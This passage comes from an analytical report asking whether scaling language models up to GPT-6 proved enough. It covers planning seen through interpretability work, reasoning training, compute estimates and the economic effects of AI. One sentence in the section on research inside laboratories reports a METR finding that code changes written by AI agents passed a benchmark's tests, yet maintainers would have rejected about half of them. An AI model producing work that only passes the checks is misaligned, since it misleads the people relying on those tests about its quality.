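That would supply part of what Branwen lacked in 2020, a way to get from a predicted loss to a list of abilities, but only part, because nobody knows the threshold for an ability until some model has crossed it. Berti and colleagues also cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

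### The comparison with children

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) directly tested the analogy with child development. They trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 with different random seeds and gave each one 96 tests of grammar and meaning every 100 training steps. A typical test paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. The copies learned the skills in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of copies.

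The comparison was with an earlier study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". Of the 48 models, 46 learned verb agreement in these three kinds of sentence in the same order.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. Three skills can be learned in only six orders, and the 48 models shared one design and one training text, so they are not 48 independent confirmations. Simple sentences are also easier and more common than relative clauses, so almost any learner might begin with them. And the models seem to have passed the relative-clause test with a shortcut, making the verb agree with the nearest noun. When agreeing with that noun gave the wrong answer, they did no better than chance.

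The models also differed from the usual picture of stages, in which one skill is complete before the next begins, and this difference favours nostalgebraist. They finished skills in a regular order, but they began to improve at nearly all of them within the first 300 steps, including the ones they finished last.

### Planning ahead

Byrnes doubted that a model which produces one token at a time could do much thinking before each one. Rhyming verse is a good test of this, because a good second line has to lead up to its last word. Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the researchers found that the model was already processing possible rhyming words at the break between the lines. They had guessed that it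 wrote word by word and chose a rhyme only at the end. To test whether these words affected the line, they inserted a different target word into the model's internal activity in 25 poems. The model ended its line on the inserted word 70% of the time, often restructuring the whole line to fit.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested whether planning comes with size by comparing five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", which requires it to already represent the coming word, "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The middle ones sometimes got "an" right, and only the largest did so more than 80% of the time. Switching off the internal features that represented the coming word made the models worse at choosing "an", and boosting those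 features helped even models that usually failed. In a similar task, models that could work out that one dog was left still wrote "there are 1 dog".

These models had more trouble with verse. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time, and when Hanna and Ameisen pushed the larger models towards a different rhyme, they switched to it in about 40% of cases. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words had. The models represented a rhyme in advance but did not write towards it, whereas Haiku apparently did.

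Other researchers find signs of planning in smaller models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) measures how well a simple classifier can predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the classifier did better with activity at the line break than just after it, and the gap grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. Hanna and Ameisen would not accept a result like this as proof of planning, since a model may contain information it never uses.

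These results suggest that models develop some planning as they grow, although the Qwen-3 models had also been trained to follow instructions. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text always supplies the correct previous word, and that a model might plan more if reinforcement learning made it continue from its own words. They also found that the models used different mechanisms for choosing articles and for writing verse. Planning therefore looks more like a collection of separate tricks, each learned when it becomes useful enough, than like a stage that a model reaches.

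### Thinking for longer

Byrnes's reader had noticed that GPT-3 sometimes did better if it talked a problem through. Wei and colleagues' survey shows that this benefit depended on the model's size. On mathematical word problems, LaMDA did better when asked to write out its steps than when asked for the answer directly, but only once it had about 68 billion parameters. The reader might not have seen the effect in GPT-3 if OpenAI had stopped at 13 billion.

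Added training can bring the same benefit to much smaller models. The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write out their working on a "scratchpad" while adding eight-digit numbers. The scratchpad helped models with as few as 40 million parameters. GPT-3 needed 175 billion to make progress on four- and five-digit addition from examples in a prompt. The comparison is unfair to GPT-3, which had no special training in arithmetic, but if that explains a gap of more than 4,000 times, the kind of training matters a great deal.

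Developers later combined the two, using reinforcement learning to train large models to reason at length. Berti and colleagues report that o3, an early OpenAI model of this kind, scored 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, above human experts. The model had both this extra training and more computation for each answer, so size alone did not produce that result.

### Rules and rare facts

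*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* doubted that networks often find rules that hold beyond their examples. The addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears directly on this, because a network that had only filled gaps between its training sums would not be expected to get 40-digit sums right. Some networks did find a rule that carried over, and larger ones found it more often. The networks differed only in size. However, the researchers had made the task easier by marking each digit's position and letting the networks write their answers backwards, and the 40-digit sums were only five digits longer than the longest training sums.

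The effect of depth gives some support to Byrnes's point about layers. Single-layer networks added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never succeeded with longer ones, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them. Highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers.

Byrnes also worried that a GPT would need many texts to learn a new concept. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues that comes close to testing this. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web pages and varied the proportion. The model began to learn the facts in the biographies only when the proportion passed a threshold. Below it, the model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one thousands of times. There was also a threshold in model size, so a larger model could learn facts that a smaller one trained on the same mixture did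 not.

The result fits Byrnes's suspicion that pretraining learns rare things inefficiently, although facts about invented people differ from concepts like quantum capacitance, and a user can always put an explanation in the prompt. It also means developers can either train a larger model or increase the share of the training data that contains what they want it to learn. The second option requires no scaling.

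## Whether scale was enough, and whether GPT-6 is transformative

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but it is not the GPT-6 that people had in mind in 2020. They meant a model three large steps beyond GPT-3, and OpenAI counted in a similar way for years. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes the company's researchers as saying that they treated each whole number as a hundredfold increase. GPT-4 came fairly close to that, but later version numbers stopped tracking size:

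| Model | Released | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ (outside estimate) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about ten times GPT-4 (outside estimate) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's largest run at the time |
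| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | – |

The judgment about GPT-5 comes from *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5 that OpenAI released under a smaller number. On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ training operations, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer. OpenAI instead took a smaller model and put more work into training it after pretraining.

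With GPT-6, OpenAI returned to larger runs. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that it was the company's first model pretrained on more than 100,000 chips. That isn't enough to work out the total, but a rough calculation is possible. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for 100 days, the run took 10 million petaflop/s-days, about 2,750 times GPT-3's. With a hundredfold increase per number, the model's version number would be

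3 + log(2,750) / log(100) ≈ 4.7

If the guess is wrong by a factor of three, the estimate changes by only about 0.24 steps, so GPT-6 Astra is probably less than two of the old steps beyond GPT-3 in raw computation.

But the same computation also achieves more than it did in 2020. A common rough estimate is that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, or about 1,000 between GPT-3 and Astra. Including this gain, Astra has the equivalent of 2.75 million times GPT-3's computation, and the formula gives 6.2. The inputs are so rough that such a close match is luck. Even so, the result fits Astra's number only if thousands of small improvements in method count as part of scaling.

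### What OpenAI added to pretraining

GPT-3 only continued text. If a user typed a question, it might answer, or it might write five more questions. In 2022 OpenAI dealt with this by training models on human feedback. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned a model on them. Other people then compared pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learned to give the preferred answer a higher score r by minimising

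−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. ChatGPT came out of this work in November 2022. A later note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes it as a "somewhat improved" version of an existing model with a more convenient web interface, and says nobody foresaw how popular it would be.

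*Reasoning training*, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024, uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. The model writes out its working before it answers, and the algorithm makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. This training changes the model's parameters, whereas talking a problem through in a prompt does not, as Byrnes had pointed out.

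Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would now need only $20 million of pretraining, with the later training unchanged. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten rough because it varies by benchmark and comes from limited data.

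Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer. Reasoning that is 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much to generate, and the developer or the user pays that for every question, whereas training is paid for once.

The last addition is tools. A *harness* is software around the model that lets it run programs, search the web, keep notes and check its results. Astra can operate a computer with a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Franzen also describes a harness from NVIDIA that solved every public level of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles on which models with ordinary harnesses scored far lower. Software outside the network can therefore contribute a lot to a test result.

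### Refinements or missing ideas

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks all of this still rests on one simple process, training a predictor on a lot of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that developers use a variety of methods, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from this training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) similarly writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

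How reinforcement learning works is a good argument for this view. A model can learn from success only if it sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the algorithm has something to reinforce, but if it would succeed once in a billion, training will probably never get started. Pretraining makes the model capable enough for the other ingredients to work. Those ingredients were not new either. Researchers had used reinforcement learning and human feedback before GPT-3, and GPT-3's users noticed within months that it did better when it talked a problem through.

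OpenAI's own measurements are the best evidence for the opposite view. In November 2026 it published the *log-perplexity* (the loss defined at the start of this report) of its pretrained models on code they had not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicted the code better because it was larger, but OpenAI did not build GPT-5 on that scale.

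*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o, from 2024, with o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. These scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. On that index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months later, 158.6. At that pace, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is about a year and a half of progress, and OpenAI achieved it with almost no improvement in pretraining loss.

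Reasoning training seems to have sped up progress too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In a note on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup was the same change as OpenAI's, a year later, while some people credit it to AI agents that help with research.

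So lennart's strict version of the claim, that "we only need to scale a specific architecture", does not describe what happened. Even the architecture has changed somewhat. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the model "lightly looped". In a looped transformer, tokens pass through some of the same layers more than once, which loosens the limit on depth that worried Byrnes.

It is much less clear whether orthonormal's "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" also fails. Rewarding a model for correct answers is not a new theory of how minds work. But it took four years for anybody to make it succeed in large language models, and few people in 2020 would have described a plan that included this step as "make GPT-3 bigger". Nobody has tried the alternative of using about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, a million times GPT-3's, on prediction alone, so the additions may have been necessary, or they may just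 have greatly reduced the compute needed.

### Whether the gains can continue

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning was a poor substitute for larger pretraining runs. He cited two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more computation to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The chart for o3 fitted this reasonably well, as 10,000 times more training raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

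Other estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining, the old step from one GPT to the next, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more computation when answering. Ord combined the two and concluded that one such step through reinforcement learning would take a million times more training computation. He thought this was because this training gives the model so little to learn from. In pretraining it can learn from every token, but in reasoning training it may write thousands of tokens and find out only whether the answer was right.

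Reinforcement learning had looked like a bargain because developers started with so little of it. If pretraining costs 1 unit, then raising reinforcement learning from 0.01 to 0.1 units increases the total by 9%:

(1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.09

The next tenfold increases are much less pleasant. Once both kinds of training cost the same, another one multiplies the bill by

(1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5

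xAI, the developer of the Grok models, appeared to have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains ran out.

His evidence is thin: it comes mostly from one kind of mathematics test and from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. He also had to assume that developers would not find much more efficient ways to do reinforcement learning. But his arithmetic about cost is sound, and Astra's success does not refute him, because OpenAI attributes its success to larger pretraining as well as reinforcement learning.

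Ord also believed that the scaling of pretraining had stalled, but later evidence counts against this. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's figures for 13 models by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and at an annual rate of about 17% in the second.

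There are several reasons for caution. The test data are OpenAI's own code. The company knows that no model trained on it, but a model that sees more code in training will improve faster on code than on text in general. The sample is also small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

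gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had. This would be a small version of the overhang that Jones described in 2020. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the slope for 2026. METR's two rates imply an average of a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate.

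Whether the recent improvement came from more computation or from better algorithms matters a great deal for orthonormal's claim. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would do much to settle the question. A third possibility is that AI is now finding the algorithms. OpenAI says that earlier models played a major part in supervising Astra's training, and Pachocki expects that a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work. If models supply whatever ideas are still missing, people would not need to make any more breakthroughs, though counting that as scaling reads the original claim generously.

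### Growth as a test of "transformative"

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That definition describes what a system can do, while orthonormal's term, "transformative AI", describes what happens to the world. Even if Brockman is right, Astra might not be transformative yet.

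The Industrial Revolution raised economic growth from a fraction of a percent a year to a few percent, though over many decades. human_generated_text, the most aggressive of the 2020 forecasters, required transformative AI to multiply the world's growth rate by 3 to 10. Growth is now about 3% a year, so that would mean 9% to 30%. The world economy now doubles about every 23 years, but it would double every eight years at 9% growth and in under three at 30%.

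human_generated_text's standard would require at least six extra percentage points of economic growth every year, and nothing like this has happened. Companies' heavy spending on data centers adds to GDP, but construction is a poor measure of what AI can do.

A data center adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether the models inside turn out to be brilliant or useless. And GDP counts only what a country produces:

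GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $70 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $70 million, and GDP rises by only $30 million. The effect of construction on GDP therefore depends heavily on how much of their equipment companies import.

Productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, is a much better test because it should rise if AI does useful work. But businesses need time to put a new model to use, so productivity figures for 2026 can provide some evidence about the models they have had for a year or more, but very little about Astra, which went on sale only in September.

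### Research inside the laboratories

One would expect an early effect at AI companies, because their staff know the models well, their work happens on computers, and a program can check much of it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR (2026) warns that lines of code are difficult to translate into research, and cites two self-reported estimates, that AI made people about four times and about two times as productive, both of which came with strong cautions. In a survey about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of work on its harness.

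Eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research. Suppose a researcher spends half the working day on code and AI makes that half eight times faster. The overall speed-up is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

and even if the coding took no time at all, it could not exceed 2. Thomas Kwa, using a more careful economic model that METR's *Notes* summarise, concludes that the reported increase in code implies a gain of somewhat more than two times for individual researchers. The same collection includes a less flattering result from March 2026, when METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that AI agents wrote and that passed a benchmark's tests.

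Even so, opinion has shifted quickly. In the spring of 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). By November, Davidson believed that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of research, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments had not yet cancelled the gain, though he thought it might later (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Early users of Astra at Latent.Space reported that it could choose and train models, label data and run whole systems, all for less than $6 an hour.

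Doubling research speed in one industry falls far short of an industrial revolution, but it could start one if faster research produces better models that speed up research again. Davidson thinks this is more likely than he used to, but far from inevitable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that loop matters less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy only as fast as people and organisations adapt to it, which they expect to take decades. A hospital or a court has to change its rules, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model does little to speed this up.

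Their view would explain how AI could change work in the laboratories quickly while the world economy kept growing at about its usual rate. It also makes orthonormal's claim hard to test soon. If every laboratory stopped at GPT-6.2 and everyone else spent 30 years learning to use it, the economy might change as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. The claim would then have been right about the model, even though there was almost no sign of it in 2026 growth.
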